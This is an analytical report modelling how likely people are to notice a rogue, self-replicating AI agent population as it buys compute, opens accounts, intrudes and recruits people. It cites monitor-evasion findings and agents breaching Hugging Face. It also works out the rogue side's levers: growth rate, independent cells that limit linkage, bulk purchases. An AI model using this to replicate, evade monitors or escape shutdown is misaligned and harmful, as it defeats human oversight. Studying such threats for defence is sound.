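# How the risk of detection accumulates as a rogue AI population acquires resources

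## What counts as an interaction and what counts as detection

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that run, and can add more agents, without permission from any responsible person or organisation. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act towards a goal, for example by writing code, sending email or placing orders, whereas a chatbot only answers. Researchers discuss this possibility under names including autonomous replication, rogue replication and rogue deployment. Much of their disagreement is about whether people would notice such a population before it grew large.

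A population of this sort could begin with orphaned instances, which are agents that keep running after somebody terminates the agent supervising them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy many agents together, describes this problem. An orphan would meet the definition if it could rent a server and start a second copy of itself, but not if it could only finish its task. People could also release self-copying agents on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports tests of self-replication, treats deliberate release and an agent's own initiative as separate threats, and adds that an agent acting alone faces extra barriers. These probably include getting money and a usable identity, both of which a human sponsor could supply.

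The agents depend on the outside world because they do not own the machines they run on. A language model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it, and every computer has an owner and uses electricity that someone has to pay for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists what autonomous replication would take: earning money, getting computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to security measures. Each of these involves someone else's property or exposes the agents to someone's attention. Copies could sit on a disk unnoticed for years, but while dormant they do no work and do not add to the number of active agents.

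### Purchases, accounts, intrusions and people

An interaction is a single act that involves the outside world and leaves a trace. Four kinds matter most here, and each has a different party most likely to notice it.

If an agent rents a server for a month, the seller sees the order, the payment details and roughly how hard the machine works afterwards. If it opens an email account, the platform keeps the time, the network address and whatever the agent typed into the form, and its staff can compare these with millions of other sign-ups. If it breaks into a university's computer and runs there, the system's owner may find an unfamiliar program or wonder why the machine has slowed down. If it offers a freelancer a fee to collect a parcel, the freelancer can ask awkward questions, turn the job down or call the police.

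The freelancer may give the one act they see much more thought than the platform's staff, who see an enormous number of acts and know very little about each. Contact with people is easy to overlook in a discussion of computer security, but *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) counts recruiting human help as a form of unauthorised resource acquisition, along with gaining elevated permissions and using restricted software interfaces.

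Adding an agent requires one-time acquisition interactions, such as opening a hosting account, and running it requires recurring upkeep interactions, such as paying the monthly bill. For example, an agent that runs on one rented server for a year might need one sign-up and twelve payments. A population that decides to avoid attention can stop making acquisition interactions by not growing, but its upkeep interactions continue for as long as its agents run.

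### The five stages of detection

"Detection" can mean anything from a line in a log file to a police raid, so this report divides it into five stages. The table follows 1,000 account creations by a rogue population through these stages, using invented numbers.

| Stage | What has happened | Accounts reaching it (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace left | A record exists, whether or not anyone reads it | 1,000 |
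| Alert raised | A person or an automatic filter marks the act as suspicious | 100 |
| Activity recognised as a rogue AI's | Someone concludes that agents with no responsible owner did it | 4 |
| Source attributed | Someone works out which agents did it and where they run | 2 |
| Activity stopped | Someone shuts those agents down | 1 |

An invented case may help explain the steep drop between alert and recognition. A rogue AI agent rents a server in the name of a small translation business. Two months later, the card company disputes a payment. An analyst at the hosting company finds that the business has no customers or premises, closes the account and records the reason as "payment fraud". The rogue population loses that server but keeps operating elsewhere. The analyst has examined a rogue AI's activity and judged it wrongful without recognising that an AI was responsible. Fraud is common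 and the label fits, so nothing in the file gives anyone a reason to ask whether a human placed the order.

In that case, somebody cut off a server without recognising what was running on it, so the stages do not always happen in order. For the same reason, closing an account is not the last stage, and the activity continues until the agents stop.

Rogue AIs do not become easier to recognize as people grow used to AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the everyday example of a company chatbot that takes a contractor's travel request and passes it to another agent, which books the flight. An airline therefore has no cause for alarm when it finds that software placed an order. It would have cause if nobody were responsible for the software, but the order form does not show whether anyone is.

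*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes causal attribution (which agent caused the outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised it). It finds that both can fail even within a single organisation, where investigators can in principle read every log. Records may be scattered across many agents, or several agents may share one set of credentials, so that nobody can tell on whose behalf a given agent acted. A rogue population has no principal, so investigators who look for one won't find one. This is only weak evidence that an agent is rogue, because the search can also fail for a lawful agent running on a shared, badly documented service account. An investigator who has seen many such accounts will probably assume this is another.

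### Probability, independence and hazard

The per-interaction detection probability, p, is the chance that a single interaction leads to detection. If p is 0.01, about one in a hundred similar interactions leads to detection over the long run, though detection could come at any point.

A value of p is meaningful only when the stage it refers to is named. For the same accounts and the same agents, the table gives p as 1 for leaving a trace, 0.1 for raising an alert, 0.004 for recognition and 0.001 for a full stop. These stages are easy to confuse in practice. A platform might correctly announce that its filters flag a tenth of fraudulent sign-ups. A reader who took that tenth as the chance of unmasking a rogue AI would, on these invented figures, overstate it by a factor of 25. Counting only the recognised cases would also be misleading, because the platform's staff would already have a hundred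 files that they might later reread with a different question in mind.

Two events are independent when the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Coin tosses are independent, so after five heads in a row, the sixth toss is as uncertain as the first. Detections of accounts on ten unrelated platforms might be close to independent. They are not independent if the ten accounts share a payment card, because an analyst who catches one has a reason to search for the card number and find the other nine.

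Hazard is the rate at which detection occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazard of recognition is 2 per cent a month, then of every hundred populations still undiscovered when a month begins, people will recognise about two during that month. The rate leaves out populations that people have already found, because they are no longer at risk of being found. Hazard depends on how often the agents interact. A population that makes a thousand interactions a month faces a far higher hazard than one that makes ten, even if p is the same for both.

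The cumulative detection probability is the chance that at least one detection has occurred after a given number of interactions. It never falls, even when the hazard does, for instance because agents become less active.

### Would a large population expose itself early?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, looked for a decisive barrier to large rogue populations in its 2024 post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* and did not find one. It also judged that shutting down hidden clusters of computers would be impractical. That judgement concerns the last of the five stages. Agents may leave traces everywhere, and people may know that a rogue population exists but still be unable to shut it down.

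The opposing view is that such a population's need for money, computing power and dealings with people would expose it. This view was much discussed in 2024, after *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) warned of a point of no return. Segerie argued that if a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large AI models, costs a dollar an hour to rent, an agent that can reliably earn more than that can pay for a copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. He expected the growth to level off at some point, but thought the surviving agents might be as hard to get rid of as an endemic virus.

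Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, disagreed in replies on the forum page *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that agents of roughly human ability would have to live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting off people's attempts to find them and shut them down. Segerie answered that people might not react at all, and that identity checks by cloud providers might not be enough. Ngo thought that depended on the size of the operation. He argued that agents spending millions of dollars on computing would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and that such organisations can fail in many ways. In another reply he wrote, "The more labor they have, the more detectable they are."

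Lawful income might also be hard to earn. Companies that run agents under human control would compete for the same customers, and competition pushes the price of AI services down towards the cost of the computing. A population that couldn't earn enough lawfully would have to steal or commit fraud, which creates victims who complain.

The sharpest exchange in the thread was about buying computing power. Ngo thought it would be hard to prevent AIs from earning money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. Ryan Greenblatt doubted this, because it would mean cutting off people who buy or rent machines with eight H100s, a standard data-centre GPU, and that could be quite difficult. Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher, went further. He wrote that untracked GPUs were spread all over the world and that he could buy or rent them from many sellers with very little identity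 checking. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries could keep laxer ones. One commenter said they had rented three such machines the week before without any identity check.

Wijk and Greenblatt have the stronger argument on the narrow point, at least for the market as it stood then. But a seller who asks for no passport still holds a payment record and can see the machine running, so p is low rather than zero. The ways around stricter rules that Wijk listed all rely on people, whether recruited buyers, go-betweens or the staff of front companies. Tight controls on purchases would therefore turn some purchases into human contacts, and whether that makes exposure more likely depends on how often people in those positions talk.

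Wijk's claim was also narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests. He agreed that the world could limit the scale of rogue operations, and did not claim that rogue agents could get even 5 per cent of all GPUs. He doubted that anyone could eliminate them all if they worked as dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Both he and Ngo could easily be right, because Ngo's argument is mostly about a large population being noticed and Wijk's is about the last cell surviving.

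Greenblatt guessed that the model might take up 5 terabytes, so it would have to be spread across eight to twelve of the eight-GPU machines. Another participant assumed 10 terabytes and twenty machines, and estimated that these might together produce about 15,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, though the network connection between them would be borderline. If each agent uses 50 tokens a second, an illustrative figure, twenty machines could serve 300 agents. Purchases of computing power would then come in bursts, with many before the first agent runs and very few as the next 299 join. Small models would not show this pattern because they run on an ordinary computer.

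METR has since studied whether AI agents inside the companies that build them could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were markedly weaker at stealth than at engineering. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Its assessment closed in mid-March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

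This is better evidence than anything in the forum thread, and it favours Ngo, but only from the alert stage onwards, because an active investigation is one that somebody has already decided to open. It also doesn't carry over easily to detection outside the AI company. A member of Anthropic's staff initiated a separate exercise, whose findings METR drew on for the report, in which a METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR found that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A company can read its own agents' reasoning, but a hosting firm or an email platform dealing with a rogue population would have only the orders and sign-up forms.

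## The simple model: every interaction is an independent chance of detection

Ngo's claim that a rogue population becomes more detectable as it does more work has a simple arithmetical version. Give every interaction the same small chance p of leading to detection, and let the outcome of one make no difference to the next. A single interaction then escapes detection with probability 1 − p. Two of them both escape with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n of them all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The only alternative is at least one detection, so:

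cumulative detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 0.001. Ten interactions give a 1 per cent chance of detection, 1,000 give 63 per cent and 5,000 give 99.3 per cent. Detection is not certain after 1,000 interactions, even though they produce one detection on average, because some populations are detected two or three times and 37 per cent are not detected at all.

Search theory, which the US Navy began to develop during the Second World War, uses the same formula for a searcher who looks repeatedly for one target. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives the example of two searches of the same area, the first with a 60 per cent chance of finding an object there and the second with a 70 per cent chance. Both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12, so together they have an 88 per cent chance of success. Ecologists use the formula too. *Comparing the cost‐effectiveness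 of drones, camera trapping and passive acoustic recorders* uses it to calculate how many days or nights of surveying it takes to find koalas at a site where they live. The same arithmetic applies to a rogue population, although it shows itself repeatedly to many observers, most of whom are not looking for it.

The assumption of independence needs more care. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, tied his methods to visual search because an observer's separate "glimpses" are essentially independent trials. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, gave each look its own probability of detection, given that all earlier looks had failed, and multiplied the chances of failure together. That product is always correct, but using it for a rogue population requires knowing how the chance of detecting the 500th account depends on the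 first 499 having gone undetected. Assuming independence removes this difficulty by treating earlier misses as uninformative. In practice they probably carry some information, since a filter that has missed 499 of the population's accounts may well be unable to detect them.

Forrest also noted that search theorists often ignore false alarms because they assume these take little of the searcher's time. That assumption is doubtful for an email platform whose staff spend much of the day on suspicious accounts that turn out to be innocent, so any realistic p has to account for the hours they lose.

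For small p there is a shorter form. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, and when p is small the terms after the first hardly matter. So (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718, and:

cumulative detection probability ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

The U.S. Coast Guard derives this expression by modelling a searcher who moves at random over an area. If the path is divided into n short pieces, each sweeping a small fraction of the area, the chance of missing the object on every piece approaches the exponential as the pieces get shorter. The area swept divided by the area searched corresponds to pn. When it equals 1, the searcher has a 63 per cent chance of finding the object, and when it equals 2, the chance is 86 per cent. The approximation is poor for a few large chances. Two looks at 0.5 each give 75 per cent and four at 0.25 give 68 per cent, while the approximation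 gives 63 per cent for both. It always underestimates the chance of detection, but for values of p below about 0.02 the error is too small to matter here.

A searcher with a perfect sensor who flew neat parallel tracks would find every target with the same effort that gives a random searcher a 63 per cent chance of finding each one. Independence is therefore an assumption about defenders as well as about rogue agents. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts and its staff inspect one a day. After 1,000 days, they are certain to have inspected a particular rogue account if they work down a list, but have only a 63 per cent chance of having done so if they pick at random each day.

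### Adding up different kinds of interaction

A real population would have several kinds of interaction, each with its own p. The chance that every interaction goes undetected is the product of the chances for each kind. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so pn becomes the number of interactions of each kind times its p, summed over all kinds. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

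| Kind of interaction | Number | p | Number × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 200 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Account creations | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Intrusions | 20 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Contacts with people | 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

The chance of at least one detection is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86 per cent. Account creation contributes half of the expected detections because, although a single intrusion is twenty times as risky as creating a single account, the population creates fifty times as many accounts. Giving up intrusions would lower the chance of detection only to 80 per cent, while giving up account creation would lower it to 63 per cent. If defenders doubled p for account creation, the chance of detection would rise to 95 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if they doubled it for purchases.

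Suppose that all four values of p are chances of an alert, and that one alert in 25 leads someone to recognise a rogue AI, as in the earlier illustration with 1,000 accounts. The total for recognition is then 0.08, and the chance of recognition is about 8 per cent. The population would very probably set off an alert somewhere, but its alerts would very probably not lead anyone to recognise it. People who disagree about whether a rogue population "would be caught" could therefore agree on every number in the table but be using "caught" for different stages.

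*An Operational Critique of Detection Laws* (1979) argues that every numerical assumption about probability in a study of the outside world must be based on objective evidence. The table's assumptions have no such basis, so the table can show only how such totals behave.

### Detection in a growing population

A fixed n suits a population of fixed size, but hazard is easier to work with when the population grows. Forrest gives the continuous version of the formula. If the hazard over a period adds up to H, the chance of no detection in that period is e^(−H).

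In this model, the population starts with N0 agents and grows exponentially at rate g, so after t days it has N = N0 × e^(gt) agents. If it doubles every 10 days, g is ln(2)/10, or about 0.069 per day. Each new agent requires k acquisition interactions, each with detection probability p. If there are several kinds of interaction, pk stands for the total found by multiplying the number of each kind by its detection probability and adding the results, as in the table. Each running agent's upkeep interactions create a detection hazard of h per day.

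Growing from N0 to N takes k(N − N0) acquisition interactions, which add pk(N − N0) to H regardless of the speed of growth.

The upkeep part depends on the number of agent-days, an agent-day being one agent running for one day. When the population has N agents it grows by gN agents a day, so the next agent takes 1/(gN) days to arrive. During that time N agents are running. Adding one agent therefore uses up N × 1/(gN) agent-days, which is 1/g, and the size of the population has cancelled out. Growing from N0 to N uses (N − N0)/g agent-days and contributes (h/g)(N − N0). Adding the two parts gives:

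chance of no detection by size N = exp[−(N − N0)(pk + h/g)]

Here exp[x] means e^x. The average of a quantity that can't be negative equals the area under the curve that gives its chance of exceeding each value. The chance of adding more than M agents before the first detection is e^(−cM), where c = pk + h/g. The area under this curve from M = 0 to infinity is 1/c, so the population adds an average of 1/(pk + h/g) agents before the first detection.

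As an example that leaves out the acquisition term, suppose each agent makes 10 upkeep interactions a day at p = 0.00001, so that h is 0.0001 a day, and the population doubles every 10 days. It then adds about 693 agents, on average, before the first detection, over 10,000 agent-days and 100,000 interactions. A population that started from a single agent would take about 94 days to add that many. The average number of interactions before detection is 1/p for any pattern of growth, and the growth rate only determines how large the population is by then.

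Acquisition can easily matter more than upkeep. If each new agent also required creating three accounts, each at p = 0.001, pk would be 0.003, about twice the upkeep term, and the average would drop from 693 agents to 225.

Most of this exposure is recent. *Weekly Incidence vs Cumulative Infections* (jefftk, 2023) shows that in an exponentially growing epidemic, the rate of new infections equals the cumulative total times ln 2, divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of 10 days, about 7 per cent of the total so far comes from the past day. The rogue population in the illustration makes half of its interactions in its last 10 days and about seven-eighths in its last 30, so a defender who searched only the last month's records would still cover most of the evidence.

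Epidemiologists derive the ratio of growth to detection in another way. Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, studied outbreaks in which each infected individual infects others at a constant rate and faces a constant rate of detection. Leaving recovery aside, the next event is always either a new infection or a detection, and the odds of each are the same whatever the size of the outbreak. The number of infections before the first detection is therefore like the number of tails before the first head with a heavily biased coin, and its average is the infection rate divided by the detection rate. With the rates used above, this again comes to 693. Their outbreaks grow by random steps, so the result does not depend on treating growth as a smooth curve. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) instead uses the average size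 of an epidemic as a shortcut to estimate when the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus would first be detected, and its predictions matched the general shape of the distribution of detection times in simulations.

The number of agents a population adds before its first detection varies widely around the average. In the illustration, half of all populations would be detected before adding 480 agents and one in ten before adding 73, while another tenth would add more than 1,596 first. The chance of detection would reach 95 per cent only after the population had added nearly 2,100 agents, three times the average. Rice (2024) found a similar gap in *NAO Cost Estimate*, which models how much genetic sequencing it takes to notice a new virus. Detecting the virus in time with 95 per cent probability took 1.5 to 3 times as much sequencing as a calculation from averages suggested.

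Trapman and Bootsma also point out that the size of an outbreak at first detection is not very informative, because the rate of spread and the rate of detection can't both be estimated from one number. If investigators found a rogue population of 700 agents, they couldn't tell from its size whether it had grown quickly under vigilant defenders or slowly under careless ones. They would need to know when it began, perhaps from the dates on old invoices.

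Some medical evidence suggests that processes of this form occur in nature. In *Characterization of Metastatic Tumor Formation by the Colony Size Distribution*, the chance that a tumour has not yet spread depends on the rate at which it seeds new tumours, divided by its own growth rate. The paper gives a ratio of about 0.018 per cubic centimetre for human breast cancer, so a tumour of 38.5 cubic centimetres has an even chance of having spread. But unlike tumours, AI agents might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

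### Is slow growth safer?

Slower growth means more exposure on the way to any given size, because g is in the denominator of h/g. The table shows this for a population that starts from one agent and adds 1,000, with the same upkeep as before and no acquisition risk.

| Doubling time | Time taken | Upkeep interactions | Chance of no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 14,000 | 87% |
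| 10 days | 100 days | 144,000 | 24% |
| 30 days | 300 days | 433,000 | 1.3% |
| 100 days | 1,000 days | 1,443,000 | Less than one in a million |

The slow population spends longer at every size, and its agents keep paying bills and logging in during that time. To reach 1,000 agents with no more accumulated risk of detection than a population that grows ten times as fast, it would have to cut its hazard per agent tenfold, either by doing less or by making each act harder to notice.

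Over a fixed period, however, slower growth does appear to carry a lower risk of detection. After 100 days, the population that doubles every 100 days has added one agent and has a 99 per cent chance of having escaped detection. The one that doubles every 10 days has added more than 1,000 agents and has a 23 per cent chance. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same model, depending on whether they worry about a rogue population existing at all next year or about it reaching a dangerous size.

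Faster growth reduces only the upkeep term, so its benefit is limited. With pk at 0.003, as in the example of three accounts per agent, even instantaneous growth would add only 333 agents on average before the first detection.

Rice's virus model behaves in much the same way. The amount of sequencing needed to detect a virus by the time it has infected a given share of people rises with its growth rate, because a fast-growing virus spends less time at each size and leaves less to find. Rice also included a delay between taking a sample and getting the result, and the sequencing needed rises exponentially with the growth rate times that delay. If a hosting company took 30 days to act on a suspicious order, an AI population that doubles every 10 days would grow eightfold in that time, while one that doubles every 100 days would grow by less than a quarter.

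The advice that "slow is safe" therefore depends on the further assumption that detectors respond to the rate of activity. A platform might flag fifty sign-ups from one network address in an hour and ignore the same fifty spread over a year. In the simple model p is the same in both cases, so spreading out the sign-ups does not reduce the population's risk of detection.

A population that stops growing isn't safe from detection either. Segerie expected rogue populations to level off at some point. If the population in the first illustration stopped at 694 agents, it would still make about 6,900 upkeep interactions a day, and its chance of remaining undetected would halve every 10 days. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (2018) describes a similar cancer model, in which the number of leukaemia cells levels off and the hazard of detection is proportional to that number.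 In that model too, the chance of escaping detection falls exponentially in the long run.

### When hazard does not rise in proportion to numbers

So far, twice as many agents have meant twice the upkeep hazard. A more flexible assumption is that the hazard grows as N^s, so that a population of N agents faces h × N^s a day, with h now the hazard for a single agent. The derivation needs only one change. Adding one agent to a population of N now contributes h × N^s × 1/(gN), or (h/g) × N^(s − 1), and summing this from N0 to N gives:

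chance of no detection by size N = exp[−pk(N − N0) − (h/(sg))(N^s − N0^s)]

Setting s to 1 gives the earlier result. The next table shows how the result changes with s, using illustrative values: no acquisition risk, a doubling time of 10 days, one starting agent and h at 0.0001 a day. The last column gives the median population size at first detection.

| s | Hazard of 100 agents compared with one | Median size at first detection |
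|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 58,000 |
| 1 | 100 times | 481 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 80 |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 31 |

Bulk buying pushes s below 1, because one payment can cover servers for many agents. In the earlier illustrative figures, a set of twenty large machines could run from one to 300 agents, so over that range the monthly bills stay the same and their contribution to s is close to zero. The 301st agent needs another set, so over thousands of agents the number of bills again rises in proportion to the population, unless single orders keep getting bigger. A seller would probably check an order for 2,000 machines much more closely than one for twenty.

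Dealings between members push s above 1. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, so if every pair exchanged messages through some outside service, that part of the hazard would grow roughly as the square of the population. A population could avoid this by dividing into separate cells. A hundred agents in ten cells of ten form only 450 pairs, and adding more cells of the same size increases the number of pairs in proportion to the population. The dozens or hundreds of separate cells that Wijk describes therefore have an advantage in this model, even without considering what the capture of one cell would reveal about the others.

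Ngo's remark that more labour makes agents more detectable holds for any s above zero, because the total hazard rises with population size. But when s is below 1, the hazard per agent falls as the population grows, so larger populations get more work done per unit of risk. The dispute about whether size protects or exposes a rogue population is therefore largely about s. No one has measured s for rogue AI agents, and it may change as bulk buying gives way to coordination problems.

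### What a run without detections can show

The formula can also be used to estimate p from a series of undetected interactions. Suppose that testers, with permission from the platforms, have agents create n accounts, and no platform raises an alert. A p of zero and a small p with some luck could both explain this. The chance of no alerts is about e^(−pn), which is less than 5 per cent if p is above about 3/n, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n. After 3,000 accounts without an alert, for example, they could put p below about 0.001.

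Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had never seen it. They stated the rule for n above 30.

Only someone who knows both n and the outcome can apply the rule. Testers working with a platform can know both. A real rogue population would know how many accounts it had opened, but not whether an analyst had spotted one and was quietly watching it. Defenders would know about the accounts they had caught, but not how many they had missed.

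A bound is also a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this with a drug that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old drug caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the new drug's risk below 1.8 per cent, which is twelve times the old drug's known rate. The bound is that high because 167 patients are too few to reveal much about the risk, and even the old drug would probably have caused no reactions among them. In the paper, combining the data with a reasonable prior belief based on the old drug gives a 0.022 per cent chance of a reaction in the next patient.

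They add that a bound meant to be cautious can err in the dangerous direction. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came to 1.8 per cent using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, but 5.3 per cent using their own estimate of that rate.

Defenders could make the same mistake. Suppose 30,000 test interactions pass without detection, so p is below 0.0001. A defender who used 0.0001 as the estimate would calculate that a rogue population making 50,000 interactions had a 99 per cent chance of exposing itself. If the true p were 0.000001, which fits the test at least as well, the chance would be 5 per cent. An upper bound on p is a cautious estimate for someone trying to hide, but a defender who relies on it may greatly overestimate the chance of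 detection.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining the upper bounds for several kinds of interaction compounds their pessimism beyond the intended 5 per cent. Suppose that testers try purchases, accounts, intrusions and contacts 1,000 times each and nobody detects anything. The upper bound on each p is about 0.003, and adding the four gives a bound of 0.012 on the chance of detection across one interaction of each kind. But if all four probabilities were at their bounds, the chance of no detections in all 4,000 tests would be about six in a million. The data support a much tighter bound of about 0.003 for the whole set.

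All of this assumes that trials are independent, but a condition such as the weather can affect many trials at once. In *Using historical dip net data to infer absence of flatwoods salamanders*, Brooks and Haas (2021) applied the cumulative formula to repeated searches of the same Florida ponds for the larvae of an endangered salamander. The chance that a single search would find larvae in an occupied pond ranged from 0.02 in the worst year to 0.88 in the best, mostly because of the weather. In the worst year, even ten searches would have had only an 18 per cent chance of success. At two ponds, searchers found larvae in 2010 and again in 2020, but none in the nine years between, despite looking every year. Repeated searches in a drought all fail for the same reason, and thousands of test accounts on one platform could all get through because of the same gap in its filter. Testers who wanted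 to use the rule of three would have to spread their trials over many platforms and many months.

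## When one detection exposes others, or none does

The simple model ends at the first detection, but a rogue population might keep operating after it. When the hosting company in the earlier example closed the invented translation business's account, the population lost one server and its other agents carried on. If the analyst had noticed that the same card paid for forty other servers, that detection could have ended the whole operation.

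Suppose first that a detection removes only the detected agent. Each agent adds another at a rate of b a day and drops out at a rate of d a day, because somebody shuts it down or it can't pay its bills. If b is larger than d, the population grows on average, however many detections there are. With the rates from the earlier illustration, b = 0.0693 and d = 0.0001, a population of 10,000 agents would lose one agent a day and add 693.

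A small population could still die out through bad luck. Let x be the chance that a single agent, together with all the agents descended from it, eventually disappears. The first thing that happens to the agent is either its own loss, with probability d/(b + d), or the addition of a second agent, with probability b/(b + d). After an addition there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability x². So x = d/(b + d) + x² × b/(b + d). This equation has two solutions, 1 and d/b. The chance of having died out starts at zero and climbs over time until it reaches the smaller solution, which is d/b whenever b is larger than d. A population that starts from N0 agents disappears only if all N0 lines do:

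chance of dying out = (d/b)^N0

At the rates above, a single agent's line has about one chance in 700 of dying out. Suppose defenders were much better, so that an agent lasted only 20 days on average (d = 0.05). A single agent's line would then die out 72 per cent of the time, but a population that started from ten agents would die out only 4 per cent of the time, and on average the population would still double every 36 days. To stop the growth, defenders would have to remove the average agent within about two weeks.

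### Following the trail from one agent to the rest

Linkage, r, is the chance that detecting one member exposes the rest of the population. The simple model assumes r = 1. If r is smaller, the population can survive several detections before one exposes the rest, and the hazard of general exposure falls from h to rh per agent. Leaving acquisition risk aside, the average number of agents added before general exposure rises from g/h to about g/(rh). With g at 0.0693 and h at 0.0001 a day, a linkage of 0.01 gives about 69,300 agents instead of 693. The result is approximate because it ignores agents lost to earlier detections, but these average only 99, a small fraction of the total.

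The difference is smaller when measured in days. A population that doubles every 10 days takes 94 days to add 693 agents and 161 days to add 69,300. Reducing linkage a hundredfold gives the population 67 more days, though it becomes a hundred times larger in that time.

Like p, r must be defined for a particular stage of detection, because it depends on what people do next. An analyst who files a case under "payment fraud" probably looks no further, which puts r close to zero. In the earlier illustration, one alert in 25 led somebody to recognise a rogue AI. If half of those recognitions led investigators to the whole population, r would be 0.5 for a recognition but only 0.02 for an alert. r also depends on what the agents share. A shared message board, like the one agents used in the break-in at Hugging Face, holds traces of every agent that posted on it.

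A detection can also expose some of the other agents but not all of them. Suppose the agents work in separate cells of m members, and a detection exposes the whole cell but nothing outside it. Each agent is then lost whenever any member of its cell is detected, so its loss rate is m × h instead of h. The population grows as long as m × h is less than g, so a cell must have fewer than g/h agents, which is 693 again. With cells of 100, the population would lose a hundred agents at a time and still double about every 12 days. This supports Wijk's doubt that anyone could eliminate a rogue operation made up of dozens or hundreds of cells. But this result holds only if the cells really are separate, and setting up a new cell can leave a trail back to the old one.

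### Why growth might need a minimum size

So far, we have assumed that an agent adds others at the same rate regardless of how many others there are. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) drop this assumption in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They define the population as the active AI systems that can help add more, and they count a controller and its subagents as one member.

The model begins with agents that work alone. In each interval, every agent tries once to add others. It succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members to exhausted budgets, expired credentials, detection and shutdown. A population of N agents therefore changes by N(κq − μ) per interval on average, and it grows if q is above μ/κ. As in the calculation with b and d, whether the population grows does not depend on its size.

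In the second version, all N agents work together on one attempt. It succeeds with probability p(N), which is separate from the detection probability p. A success adds κN agents, as if it let each member bring in κ more. The change per interval becomes N(κp(N) − μ), and size now matters because larger groups succeed more often.

Crawley and Tanaka derive the form of p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each extra level of depth resolves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise have failed, that each level multiplies the work by a fixed factor, and that the work a group can do is proportional to its size. It follows that doubling the population always multiplies the remaining chance of failure by the same number, 2^(−β), where β measures how much the agents gain by collaborating:

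p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate that testers measured with a group of N_ref agents. Setting p(N) equal to the break-even value μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, break-even is 20 per cent and β is 0.035, which makes the critical size about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population that could not sustain itself, even though 500 of the same agents could grow. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in experiments in the 1930s that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

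The figure of 463 depends heavily on β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. Across that range, the critical size in the example falls from about 1,800 agents to 88. They treat the fits only as a consistency check, because each uses three data points and the test did not involve adding agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, far more than in any group with published results on hacking.

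The equation also tracks the average population, which can mislead when all the agents succeed or fail together. If, for illustration, κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, which are consistent with the example, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. At the break-even rate of one success in five, the average stays level. But one success and four failures multiply a population by 1.8 × 0.8^4, or about 0.74, so a typical population shrinks while a few lucky ones become very large. A typical population would need a success rate of about 27.5 per cent to stay the same size, which requires nearly 7,800 agents.

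Defenders can make a considerable difference in this model. If they raised the loss fraction by a quarter, break-even would rise from 20 to 25 per cent and the critical size for the average population would rise from 463 to about 2,900. But the same increase would barely slow the population's growth in the first illustration, where additions outnumber losses by almost 700 to one.

### How detection could set a maximum size

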